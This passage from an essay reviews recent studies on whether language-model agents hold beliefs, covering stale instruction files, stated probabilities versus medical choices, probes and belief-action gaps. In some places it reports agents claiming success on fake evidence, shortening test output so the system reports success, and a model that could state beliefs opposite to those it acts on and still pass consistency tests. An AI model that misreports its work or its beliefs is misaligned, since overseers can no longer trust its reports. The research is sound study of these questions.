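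In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues followed, the agent never successfully retried the command. It continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. It may have given up on the file and tried something else, so this doesn't show that it still believed the file was there. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), coding agents typically carry on long after success has become impossible, and in 26% of failed runs they claim success on the basis of fake evidence. They start doing this when recovery becomes impossible, so the false claims result from failure rather than cause it. An agent that reports an invented test result may know that the result is false. If it believed the result, it should rely on it in later work, for example by leaving the supposedly passing code alone.

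### Holding to an old picture after new evidence

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house that sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one. Wang, Leong and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. At several points in each case, they added a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact and measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer.

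Before their previous action, the agents on average favoured neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer, and they still leaned towards it after seeing the result. When the researchers added a true description of the situation, the agents gave the right answer and completed more tasks.

Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent had ignored its observation, so its wrong answers are not surprising, and the results do not show how common the problem is. Within these cases, though, the agent's answer, its needless search and its improvement after correction are all what we would expect if it believed that it had not yet found a knife. Success rates also rose when the agent had to predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what it saw and then update a written summary. On one set of tasks, this method had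 a success rate of 49.8%, against 46.3% for asking the agent to reflect several times.

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore three rooms containing 12 objects, then moved or turned four of the objects to make the agent's information false, and let it explore again. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified nearly all the changes when they received text descriptions. When they received images, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction for 68.9% of the turned objects, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 51.1%. Each object could face one of four ways, so random answers would have repeated the old direction about a quarter of the time.

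This resembles a rat that keeps returning to the old well, but the models could hardly tell which way objects faced even before anything changed, when only 20% to 32% of the directions on their maps were correct. Repeating an earlier guess is reasonable if the new image seems no clearer than the old one.

The results for position are better evidence, because the models were more accurate about where objects were and their remaining errors still leaned towards the old positions. On a scale where zero means no lean, GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% with images and Gemini 3 Pro 14.4%. But models do not hold on to old beliefs in every kind of task. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* estimated models' beliefs from their reasoning and from the experiments they chose, and ruled out the possibility that the models were sticking to their initial expectations.

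### Instructions that used to be true

The closest parallel to moving a rat's food is an experiment on real software projects. Many projects contain a file of instructions that coding agents read at the start of every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three projects where this file still gave the old location of code that developers had moved. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix bugs in these projects in 732 runs. In some runs they left the outdated line in place, and in others they corrected or removed it.

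In one project, the file contained a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs with the outdated line, in no runs with the corrected line, and in one run without the line. The outdated line clearly caused the error, but agents might have run the command to follow the file's instructions, whatever they believed about the folder.

Obedience is a less complete explanation for the results from another project, where the file included an instruction to put new code in a folder that had since moved. Even after Mehtiyev and colleagues removed every mention of the old folder, agents looked for it in 20 of 80 runs, because the project's structure suggested it should be there. In the third project, the outdated line named a file that none of the bugs required, and no agent went to the old location in any of 84 runs. Agents used the false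 information only when it was relevant to their task, as we would expect of a belief. If the line had triggered a fixed response, it should have had some effect in the third project too.

The agents also responded well to contrary evidence. In 130 of the 133 runs in which an agent used an outdated location, it later reached the right one, usually after searching the project. This took a median of two further calls. When the agents ran the test command, they shortened its output in a way that made the system report success instead of an error. In Sonnet's runs, the text of the output still said that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, and in all 40 the agent went on to run the real tests. It must have responded to the text, because the success signal alone would have given it no reason to try again.

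None of the agents corrected the instruction file or suggested correcting it, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the mismatch. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, so this does not show that they still believed the old line. But the next instance to work on the project would read the same line and probably make the same mistake.

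## Whether stated beliefs predict choices

A coding agent that looks for a folder in its old location can also answer a question about where the folder is. Rats and jays can't answer questions, so researchers can infer their beliefs only from behaviour. With a language model, an experimenter can compare a stated belief, such as the probability the model gives for an event, with a choice that should depend on it. If the choices are consistent with the stated beliefs across many cases, a natural explanation is that the same beliefs influence both what the model says and what it chooses.

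### What consistency requires

Suppose a model reports a 40% chance that a patient has kidney disease and recommends against a test. The advice fits the estimate if the model gives more weight to avoiding needless tests than to avoiding missed cases. One statement and one choice can hardly ever contradict each other when we don't know the model's preferences.

Many choices together can show that a model isn't acting on its stated beliefs. If it recommends tests for patients it puts at 20% but not for those it puts at 40%, no sensible weighing of missed illnesses against unnecessary tests explains both choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. They assume only that the value of an action depends on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on other details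 in the patient's description. Without this assumption, anyone could explain any choice by supposing that the model preferred that action for that particular patient. As Wilder, who took part in this work, points out in a blog post, bizarre enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so a test for belief has to include some standard of rationality.

### Why the statement and the choice need separate contexts

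Once a language model has written "80%", it will probably go on to write a choice that fits that number, even if the number was a guess. Agreement between a stated belief and a choice in the same reply may therefore show only that the model writes coherent text.

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether models' stated beliefs predict their choices in the trust game. In this game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The other player receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount people send, and then had the models play 50 characters with different traits. They compared the predicted ranking of the groups by amount sent with the ranking in the role-play, on a scale from −1 for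 the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

When the role-play prompt also contained the model's own predictions, the median score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 27B, it fell from 0.4 to about zero. Leaving the predictions in the prompt would therefore have made the two Llama models seem much more consistent than they were without them.

The trust game tells us little about whether models act on their beliefs. The three models tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Mannekote and colleagues also found that the models usually got worse at forecasting their own moves as the game went on, but both kinds of prediction were about how a character would behave. A novelist can believe that old people are generous and still write about a mean old man, which is different from believing that a patient is ill and failing to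 act on it.

Yamin and colleagues ask a model for the probability in one context and for the choice in another. Researchers who study people can't do this, because stating a belief can change what a person does next, and they can't make the person forget having stated it. But the model's two answers come from separate instances, which may have reasoned differently about the same patient.

### Whether the stated probability leaves anything out

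If a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on, its choice should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Let *θ* be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, *p* the stated probability and *a* the model's choice. Yamin and colleagues require that

Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*).

Suppose the model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having the disease, then diagnoses it in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 30 patients in each group have the disease, the model passes this sufficiency test. If 45 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the others have it, the model fails, because its choices must have drawn on information about the disease that its stated probabilities did not reflect.

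The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate, since people can also act on wrong beliefs. If 50 patients in each group were ill, the model would have badly underestimated the risk but would still pass.

The test does not require perfect rationality either. Yamin and colleagues consider any agent whose probabilities of choosing each action, *q*ₐ, make the following as large as possible:

Σₐ *q*ₐ[*p* *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*a*, 0)] − *C*(*q*).

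Here *u*(*a*, 1) is the value of action *a* if the patient is ill, and *u*(*a*, 0) is its value if the patient is healthy. The term *C*(*q*) allows for imperfect choices. Depending on its form, it can describe an agent that sometimes picks a slightly worse option at random, or one that is reluctant to depart from a default. In every case, the patient's description affects the choice only through *p*, so two patients with the same *p* have the same chance of each diagnosis, whether or not they are ill.

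### Whether choices shift in the right order

The sufficiency test isn't enough by itself. A model that stated random numbers and made random choices would pass it, since its choices would carry no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also test whether choices shift in a consistent order as the stated probability rises.

With only two options, the model should recommend a test more often as its stated probability of illness rises. But their models had three options, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. For each action, let *d*ₐ = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), which is how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The average of these values over the model's choices, Σₐ *q*ₐ*d*ₐ, must never fall as *p* rises, and must increase whenever the mix of choices changes.

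The table gives an invented example in which *d*ₐ is 1 for diagnosing the condition, 0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses it | Rules it out | Defers | Average of *d*ₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 |

The average rises at each step, so this model passes. Testing each option separately would be a mistake because the share of deferrals rises and then falls. Since nobody knows the model's real values for *d*ₐ, the researchers search for any set of values that makes the average rise at every step. If the model made the same choices at 80% as at 20%, no such set would exist.

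### Results from medical cases

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with a lot of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller Llama-4 Scout. Two of their four tasks used real patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used artificial cases of fever and crying in children, drawn from statistical models that a specialist built. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every question five times.

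All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the shortfall, the researchers trained one program to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and another from the probability and the model's choice. On average, adding the choice reduced the error by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' stated probabilities are imperfect but fairly good summaries of what guides their choices. But the reduction varied a lot between tasks. For heart disease, it was at least 10% for every model, and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

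The models did better on the order test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, though none of those involved diabetes. Six more were inconclusive, because the researchers found no clear evidence that choices moved in the wrong direction but could not establish that they always moved in the right one. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever cases clearly failed.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without having a hidden belief that differs from its stated one. Suppose it states 30% whenever its estimate is between 25% and 35%, but chooses using the exact estimate. It will diagnose the disease more often in patients with estimates near 35%, and more of those patients will be ill. Its choices will then give information about who is ill that the rounded number does not, even though the model has only one belief about each patient. All the combinations still failed after the stated probabilities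 were adjusted to match how often patients were really ill, but this adjustment could not recover detail lost in rounding.

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model says that a patient is as likely to be over 50 as under, and gives a 40% chance of illness if the patient is over 50 and 10% if under. The chance of illness when the patient's age is unknown should then be 25%, so an answer of 20% would be inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues found that language models were usually much less consistent in this way than a simple statistical model, and that language models whose choices fitted their statements well were not necessarily more consistent.

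Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence in a model's forecasts by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. A model that gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 55% chance that it won't should be willing to pay $1.15 for a pair of tickets that together pay exactly $1. They found substantial incoherence in forecasts of events based on stock returns, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse. This counts against the models on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. But incoherent forecasts could still influence choices, and people's probabilities often fail to add up too.

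### Why a model could pass without believing what it says

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, some roughly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would have produced the same pattern of statements and choices across the patients' true conditions. If the model fails either test, no such agent could have. So an observer who has only these data and assumes nothing about the model's preferences cannot tell a model that passes from an agent that really holds those probabilities. This applies only to cases like those in the experiment, and the model might behave differently with other patients or another kind of decision.

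Suppose a model halves all its estimates before stating them, so that it states 30% but acts on 60%. The halved numbers rank the patients in the same order and lose no information, so the model passes both tests. An observer who took the stated numbers as the model's actual estimates would conclude that it diagnoses the disease on weak evidence.

A model that always stated the opposite of the belief it acted on would also pass these tests. If it said 90% when it acted on a 10% chance of illness, its choices would still shift in a regular order as the stated number rose. Taking its statements as its beliefs, we would have to infer that it wanted to diagnose healthy patients and send sick ones home. We would reject this interpretation because we assume we know roughly what a medical assistant is likely to want, but the tests were designed to avoid assumptions about preferences.

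Yamin and colleagues accept that passing is closer to a failure to disprove the stated belief than to proof of it, and that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by telling the model how to weigh the two errors, if the model follows the instruction.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has one degree of belief, *z*, about each case. Nobody observes *z* directly, and every answer reflects it imperfectly, so they don't treat any single answer as the belief. If they can infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief about that case.

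For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they use the equation

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0,

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*). The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ, which gives the threshold for that decision. A larger *β*ⱼ means a sharper switch around the threshold. For example, with a threshold of one third and a *β*ⱼ of 2, the model says yes 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 80% of the time when *z* is 0.5. When the model states a probability, the equations allow its answer to vary around *z*.

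Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, kidney disease, a model read a patient's profile and decided whether to recommend screening. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and decided whether to vote against a certain player. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

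Every model gave 16 answers per case. Three reported how likely something was, using a number, a range and a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One responded to a plain request to decide, and the other 12 responded to prompts that specified when to say yes, in one of three ways. For instance, the prompt might contain an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of illness is at least 20%, a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test. All three imply a threshold of 20% for someone who maximises the expected score.

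After fitting the equations on one set of cases, the researchers tested them on new cases. They inferred *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order, with guessing scoring 0.5. Predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 for the strongest models and much lower for small models. The small models' decisions tended to change with *z*, but weakly and erratically, while the strong models' decisions came closer to switching at a threshold.

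The equations' accuracy does not seem to come merely from having many adjustable parts. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, though it should have if the reports and the decisions had depended on different assessments. For the strongest models, equations fitted on two domains also predicted decisions in the third, and equations fitted on two ways of specifying the threshold predicted decisions under the third. These predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

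The best models also reported their beliefs well. Their single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the *z* that the researchers inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, a single stated probability was much less predictive.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated a version of Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test, using *z* in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, decisions then carried little information about the truth beyond *z*, with average violations below 5% on a scale adjusted for how common each outcome was. This fits the suggestion that all 16 combinations had failed the original test partly because the reports were imprecise. But the two results are hard to compare directly, because Smolin and Wilder used different models and tasks, and they estimated *z* partly from the same decisions they were testing for extra information.

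### Equivalent questions and different thresholds

A model can rank cases consistently and still not act as its stated probabilities and instructions imply. If it gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, it turns down an average gain of 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder looked for such mismatches by comparing the threshold in each prompt with the value of *z* at which the model switched.

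Weaker models often switched at the wrong point, and at different points for equivalent questions. Many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same action when the prompt gave a threshold. This could be risk aversion, which is not irrational, but it is harder to infer a belief from one decision when the threshold depends on the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison of thresholds, came closest to the instructed values and was largely free of these effects.

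Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but not as exact probabilities that they look up and compare with a threshold. People are often like this. Someone may be surer that a friend is at home than that the shops are open, and act accordingly, without being able to give consistent numbers for either.

### Branching from the same reasoning

If a model states its belief in one context and makes its choice in another, the statement can't influence the choice, but the model may reason its way to a different view in each. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain without asking for a number, and sampled five lines of reasoning for each case. They then continued each line five times, asking for a probability each time.

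A model's answers to the same case were more similar when they continued the same reasoning than when they continued different reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. So two instances that read the same patient's profile can reach noticeably different estimates.

In a larger version, the researchers sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case and asked for all 16 answers after each. Reports and decisions predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, sometimes much better. Reports from a different line of reasoning still had some predictive value. Instances of one model therefore seem to start with similar views and then develop their own. This supports treating the instance as the believer when it has reasoned about a case.

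This design is better than using two unrelated contexts because the statement and the choice share a history, but neither branch contains the other's answer. It also suggests another reason for the failures in Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test. If one instance reasons to 25% and another to 40%, the choice made at 40% may reveal something that the statement of 25% left out. But shared reasoning brings back some of the original problem. If the text says that the patient is probably healthy, both branches may just be following that sentence, though a person who thinks something through before deciding also relies on the conclusion they reached.

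### Bets against stated confidence

In earlier experiments, models seemed to ignore their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet. In every condition, each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its stated or measured confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

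To bet correctly, a model has to compare its own probability for an event with the market's. Suppose the model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents but is worth only 60 cents to the model, while the opposite ticket costs 20 cents and is worth 40. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though it thinks the event is likely to happen. A model that always backed the likelier outcome would count as inconsistent here, even if its choice depended directly on its belief.

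Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet properly in artificial settings such as a fair coin toss. But both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, so that example cannot reveal this mistake. The models also saw the market's odds only when they had to bet, and those odds were new evidence about the question. The prompt described the market as fair and free of sure profits, which a model could take to mean that the odds were right and no bet was worth making. But it also included an instruction to bet in line with their own beliefs, so a change of mind does not fully explain their bets.

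A model's choices of side under two different payoff rules had a correlation of around 85% to 90%, so something stable guided its bets, perhaps a rule about betting or a belief that the confidence measures missed. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, which are well behind current models. The result may not hold for newer ones, because framing effects shrink a lot in stronger models.

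The same models looked more consistent in another test. Pal and colleagues told them that an answer was wrong and recorded whether they kept it. A model that acts on its confidence should more readily give up answers it is less confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that greater confidence always went with greater persistence, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The results varied a lot by subject. On one set of factual questions, Llama was more likely to give up an answer the more confident it was.

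### Overconfident models that act on their estimates

A model's statements can be quite wrong and still fit its choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and a model could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half.

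All the models overestimated their chances, even after repeated failures. But they mostly accepted a contract when their own estimate was above a certain level and declined when it was below. Barkan and colleagues worked out what preferences would make each model's choices rational, given its estimates. For example, if a model that has earned nothing so far accepts only above 70%, it should be indifferent at exactly 70%. There, 0.7 times the value of gaining a dollar must equal 0.3 times the harm of losing one, so losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. By this method, all the models were averse to risk, as people usually are.

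The models made poor choices because they overestimated their own abilities. Those choices would have been reasonable if the estimates had been right, so they resemble errors that a false belief would explain. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more cautious after failing. By the fifth contract it accepted about half the time, as a perfect judge of its own ability would, though its stated estimates fell only a little.

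The models had to give their estimate and their decision in the same reply, with the estimate first, so a model could have written "85%" and then "yes" because the two go together in ordinary text. Barkan and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that models report their confidence reliably, but agreement between answers given in separate contexts, or in separate branches from the same history, would be much stronger evidence. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also behind the current leaders.

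### Whether the number measures confidence

It is unclear whether any of these numbers measures a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring credences may fail even if models have them.

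A model asked for its confidence may give a different number each time, because the software selects tokens partly by chance. Researchers can instead ask the underlying question many times and count how often each answer appears, but the counts depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If a model gives "yes" a 73% chance and "no" 27% at a temperature of 1, the chance of "yes" rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at a temperature of 2. It would be odd to say that changing this setting changed how confident the model was.

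Reading token probabilities directly avoids repeated sampling but raises another problem. A credence concerns a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, whereas the model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It could agree by writing "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of these words. It might also write "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

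Smolin and Wilder's method meets some of these objections. It does not identify a credence with any one report or token, and it sets the temperature at 1, which Keeling and Street regard as the least arbitrary value. It also tests how well reports fit decisions. Keeling and Street note that, on a behaviourist view, a credence is just a quantity we derive from an agent's consistent choices. The strongest models now give quite good evidence of credences in this sense, at least for the kinds of decision Smolin and Wilder studied.

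But Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute confidence to a model usually mean that it has a real mental state that helps cause its behavior. A representationalist would require a state inside the model that corresponds to *z*, but researchers calculate *z* from the model's answers, which does not show that such a state exists.

Consistency between stated probabilities and choices is not enough to show belief. Suppose an online risk calculator works out a patient's chance of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, and recommends a test if the chance is above 20%. Its recommendations would always follow from its stated probability, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could reply, as Dennett did about the thermostat, that we can already predict everything the calculator does from its design. Nobody can do this for a large language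 model, and nobody built into it a formula for judging who is lying in a game of Werewolf. Attributing beliefs therefore explains more about the model than about the calculator, though a representationalist could still ask whether the model's internal states do anything that the calculator's do not.

### Decisions with nothing at stake

Most of these experiments describe a problem and ask for one answer. When a model recommends a test for kidney disease, no patient has the test and the model gets no feedback on whether it was right. Such an answer is closer to action than a stated probability, because the model has to weigh possible outcomes and choose an option. But it can also be a statement about what someone should do. If a model has learned from human text that people describe 60% risks and recommend tests in the same circumstances, its reports and recommendations may agree even if it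 has never used an estimate to achieve anything.

Barkan and colleagues' contracts come closer to action, since a model that accepted one had to write the program and then found out whether it worked. They also had ten models work on longer repairs to real software projects and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. But the models could not give up a repair to avoid a loss, so the experiment didn't test whether they acted on these estimates.

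Smolin and Wilder name multi-step tasks as an important next test, and their branching method would suit them well. Suppose a fault could be in either of two files, and the agent has to pay for each search. As in the proposed devaluation test, the experimenter questions a copy of the agent before each choice, asking how likely each file is to contain the fault. The experimenter also varies the search prices. If the copies' answers predict which file the original searches, when it gives up on that file and how much it will pay to search the other, then the stated probabilities fit a series of actions, and the agent has to deal with the results of those actions.

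## When an agent has the information but does not act on it

Language-model agents sometimes describe their surroundings correctly and then act in ways that do not fit the description. People do something similar. A driver who sets out for the shops may end up at the office by mistake, but would have said correctly where the shops were if asked on the way. Nobody would conclude that the driver had no belief about where they were. Whether an agent's mismatch counts against its having beliefs depends on what causes it.

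In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in GPT-OSS-20B, the small open model that Arghal and colleagues had tested in mazes. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 runs on a single nine-by-nine grid, where the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door. Before each move, the model saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves.

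### Two reasons for a bad move

A move can be bad because the agent is unsure of its situation, or because the agent doesn't make the move that its own information favours. To tell these cases apart, Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model believed and what it wanted. For belief, they trained probes to read from the model's activations where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes give probabilities, such as a 75% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 25% chance that it is in the next. For desire, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from the agent's choices. It gives every state of the game a value so that, as far as possible, the agent's moves lead to states with higher values.

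Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of being in cell X and a 25% chance of being in cell Y, and its two possible moves lead to states with these values.

| Move | Value if it is in X | Value if it is in Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Given this belief, moving up is better. An agent that moves right gives up 6 − 4 = 2, which is the belief-action gap. If the agent knew where it was, it would move up in X and right in Y, for an average of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. The value of information is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, and the total expected loss from moving right is 2 + 1 = 3. An agent that moved up would still lose 1 because of its uncertainty, but its belief-action gap would be zero.

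In general, let *g*(*a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to, *c* the action the agent chose, and E the average over the states it might be in. Then

gap = maxₐ E[*g*(*a*)] − E[*g*(*c*)]

value of information = E[maxₐ *g*(*a*)] − maxₐ E[*g*(*a*)],

and the two add up to the total expected loss. Comparing an agent with a player that can see everything would give only the total. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) avoids this in long decision tasks by comparing each agent with a program that applies probability theory to exactly the same observations.

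### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer at once. With reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, so the moves fitted the estimated beliefs and values better. But the average value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, and the total loss fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The decoded belief was less certain after reasoning. On states left out of the probes' training, their top prediction of the agent's position was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

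A less certain decoded belief is weak evidence that the model itself became less sure where it was as its choices improved. The later probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the activations may have more to do with the chosen move than with the agent's position. The model can also look back at the grid whenever it needs to. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as it reasoned. Its answers became slightly more certain once its preferred move had stopped changing, and about 83% were correct both before and after that point.

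The fall in the gap is also hard to interpret because the values are inferred from the agent's own moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it. In states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it. Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. If the fitted values are wrong, even a model that acts perfectly on its beliefs will appear to have a gap, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set of values described the model's aims better. Conversely, if the values were flexible enough to fit every move, the gap would nearly vanish however badly the agent played, as long as the decoded belief was accurate.

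In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted the values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They think this suggests that the model's activations contain a clearer ranking of the moves than its behaviour shows. But the best moves should be easier to predict in any case, because they follow a regular pattern and the model's own moves vary partly by chance.

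### Whether a decoded estimate is a belief

The prompt contains the whole grid, so a probe could succeed because the activations preserve that text, as the Othello model's activations might have preserved the list of moves. Okcu and colleagues accept that their probes show only what someone can decode, not what the model believes.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can be related to information. A system contains information if someone examining its internal states could recover it. It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions it reaches and keeps. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether those conclusions are justified. An agent that contains the location of a wall without using it may never have had a belief about where the wall is, in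 which case it has not failed to act on one.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) avoids some of these problems. In one of its games, a model and a simulated opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all the past moves, but not how likely the opponent is to choose A. The model is told to maximise its points, so the researchers don't have to infer its values from its moves. They used probes to estimate what three open models took the opponent's strategy to be, and calculated the best reply to each estimate.

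In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play. But the model's play was a mixture of probabilities for A and B, and any mixture earns less on average than always choosing the better option, so a game could count toward the 95% even if the model favored the better option. The size of the model's gains is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B made only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only the model's most likely choice.

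Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves rather than reading its results from the model's activations. They trained an equally simple predictor on the facts in the prompt, without the activations. It did poorly at identifying which of two kinds of opponent the model faced when the kinds differed in a complicated way, so the model must have worked some of this out. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, and the payoff comparison relied on that estimate. The comparison does not depend on probes alone, however, because the models also earned less than they would have by acting on the estimates they stated when asked.

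Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, give another reason for caution about probes. They gave small models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe could tell altered problems from unaltered ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98 where guessing scores 0.5. Yet it scored only about 0.5 at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. When the researchers had the model redo the faulty step, the probe flagged an error much less often, but the answers got no better.

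These models had no tools and no environment, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents, though Goel and colleagues present it as relevant to coding agents. The probe may have detected an unusual number in the text that the models never treated as a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that they believed an answer was wrong and carried on anyway.

### Walls that the model reported and walked into

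Okcu and colleagues examined 13 decisions, most of them chosen because something had gone wrong. In three, the model tried to move into a wall. They then showed it the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning but not its final move, and asked which neighbouring cells were walls. In all three cases, it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. These are the most vivid cases in the experiments, and they don't depend on probes or fitted values.

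Three cases cannot show how common this is, and the researchers describe them only as illustrations. The question may also have led the model to examine a part of the grid it had neglected when choosing its move. If so, it formed the belief only when asked. The errors may also be due to chance, which the researchers could check by repeating each decision a hundred times. Walking into the wall twice in a hundred attempts would be like a slip of the tongue, but doing so 80 times would need another explanation.

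Okcu and colleagues also looked on a larger scale for a link between reports and decisions. As the model reasoned, they repeatedly forced an early answer to see which move it preferred, and asked six questions about the walls next to it, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one.

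Even so, the model's actions may have matched its beliefs. All six questions concern the agent's immediate situation, whereas a good move depends on the whole route. The model could know that the cell to its left is open but change its mind about whether the corridor beyond it leads to the key, and none of the questions could detect that change.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

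To find out what determined the model's moves, Okcu and colleagues took the first part of its reasoning from one decision and attached it to the prompt from another, in which it had made a different move. When they then forced an answer, the model assigned a probability of about 60% to 67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move that went with the grid in the prompt.

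Adding a single sentence could also change the model's move. The researchers added a remark that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time if it had given a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have chosen, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

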